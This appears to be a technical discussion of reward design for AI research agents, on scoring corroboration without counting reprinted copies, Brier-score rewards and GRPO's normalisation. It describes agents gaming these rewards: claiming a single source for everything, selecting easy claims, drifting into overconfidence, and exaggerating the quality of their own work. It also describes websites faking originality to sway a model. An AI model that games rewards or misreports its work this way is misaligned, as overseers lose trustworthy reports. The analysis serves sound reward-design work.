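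An original is useful partly because someone can check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency found the errors in the Niger letters soon after it received the papers themselves. But an original can be false or unsupported. In case D, the original is the unsourced sentence, so an agent that traced all ten pages back to it would earn the full reward for a claim nobody had checked. The reward would therefore have to depend on whether the original describes an observation, a measurement or a document.

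A website could also pretend to be the original by deleting the agency's credit and adding "our reporter counted the houses". Kawada and Kellis found that a stated origin affects how much weight a model gives to evidence, even if nothing confirms it, so anyone who controls the text can exploit this.

Some originals aren't online, such as the hospital's log or a reporter's notes. If the reward required them, it would penalise honest answers for lacking records the agent couldn't open. To avoid this, the reward could compare the cited page with the best source the agent could have reached, but the training program would have to identify that source.

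### Showing the judge one report from each group

The training program could instead group the copies and show the judge only one report from each group. When Metales and colleagues tried this, all four judges accepted fewer copied lies, although Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer truths. The method can pass the first test for every copy the program recognises.

However, two reports from the same source can contain different information. For example, an official might take three separate measurements and publish each one. In their test, where two sources each give three reports, Shao and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a program loses if it counts each source only once. The table shows the typical difference from the exact probability, in percentage points, for two versions of the rule.

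| Correlation between reports from one source | Use the first report | Use the majority of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 (complete copies) | 0 | 0 |

Using the majority loses less information, because one mistaken report can't determine which claim is attributed to the source. The choice makes no difference for complete copies, so the simpler rule is enough for agency reprints.

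Reading the same document again adds less evidence than taking another measurement. Suppose a document's error and a reader's error each have a variance of 1, so one reading has a total variance of 2. Averaging many readings of that document would bring the variance close to 1 if the reading errors were unrelated. But *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* estimated a correlation of 0.72 between a language model's reading errors when it repeatedly extracted information from one document. With that correlation, averaging could not bring the variance below 1.72.

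Developers can test whether instructing their judge to count each source once helps it. Shao and colleagues suggest asking the judge questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and comparing the errors in its stated probabilities. They warn against checking only whether the judge follows the instruction. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in 165 of 744 cases with independent reports, but its answers became more accurate. Opus and Sol matched it in every case and became less accurate.

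### Paying for an accurate statement about sources

An agent could earn a bonus for correctly stating that a claim has only one source. For the flood, it might write that the figure of 340 houses comes from one newspaper and that the other articles repeat it. The training program would check this statement against its own grouping of the pages. It would penalize the agent for writing "several sources confirm the figure" instead.

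This design addresses the third test, but another part of the reward could cancel the bonus. A judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro might reject the claim because of the accompanying statement that the articles share a source. To prevent this, the program could remove that statement before the judge assesses the claim, and score the statement separately.

Notes about sources can also weaken good evidence. *Copies or Sources?*, another paper that Shao and colleagues discuss, found that such notes reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds, or 1 to 3 percentage points near a probability of 50%.

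The agent might also learn to say "only one source" about everything. If 80% of the training claims had a single source, it would be right 80% of the time without checking anything. The program could counter this by giving single-source and multiple-source claims equal total weight in the reward. Even then, the agent could only report what its search found. In Mobius and colleagues' index, most facts that seemed to come from one outlet in a single query had appeared at others too, so to be accurate in such cases the agent would need to say "the only source found" instead of "the only source".

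Raja mentions a related result by Prakash, called the "Provenance Paradox". If AI systems can exaggerate the quality of their own work, choosing between them by reported quality can be worse than choosing at random. A bonus for statements about sources therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on what the agent says.

### Scoring confidence against checked answers

A reward can discourage agents from double-counting copies without identifying the copies at all. The agent states a probability p for each claim, and the program later checks whether the claim is true. One suitable reward is

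1 − (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for stated probabilities. On average, an agent earns the most by stating the correct probability.

Suppose a claim appears in one source that is right 80% of the time and in two copies of that source. An agent that recognises the copies states a confidence of 0.8 and earns an average reward of 0.840. An agent that treats all three as independent states 0.985 and earns an average of 0.806. With enough checked answers, an agent could learn that identical pages justify little extra confidence, even if nobody labelled them as copies.

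GRPO can reverse this incentive because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and four of eight attempts give it a confidence of 0.8 while the other four give 0.985. If the claim is true, the overconfident attempts score slightly higher and get an advantage of +0.94. If it is false, they score much lower, but dividing by the spread makes their advantage only −0.94. Their average advantage is therefore +0.56, so training favours overconfidence. Developers can avoid this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the spread.

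The training program should also choose the questions in advance, rather than let the agent choose which claims are scored. Otherwise the agent could raise its average score by stating only obvious facts with near-certainty and leaving out uncertain claims, including many with a single source.

The greatest difficulty is that someone has to check the answers, and developers use corroboration mainly when they don't have known answers to check against. They could score a sample of claims that experts can verify, such as those about flight times or entries in land registers, but what the agent learns from these may not carry over to a disputed event with no official record.

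### Corroboration as a bonus

Where an answer key exists, correct answers can earn a small bonus for corroboration. Zhang and colleagues do this with citations. They report that agents trained this way on short-answer questions also did well on open-ended research tasks, so the benefits may extend beyond questions that have a key.

A corroboration bonus could follow the same pattern:

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × min(n, 3)/3 if the claim is correct, and 0 otherwise

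A false claim now earns nothing, however many pages repeat it. But if n counts pages, a correct claim earns 0.8 with one source and 1 when two reprints are added, so the bonus still fails the first and third tests. If n counts evidence roots, the claim earns 0.8 with or without the reprints, as long as the program recognises them as reprints.

Shrinking the page-counting bonus doesn't solve the problem under GRPO, which divides score differences by the standard deviation within each group of attempts. If every attempt at a question is correct, the bonus is the only difference between their scores, so a bonus of 0.01 favours reprints as strongly as one of 0.3.
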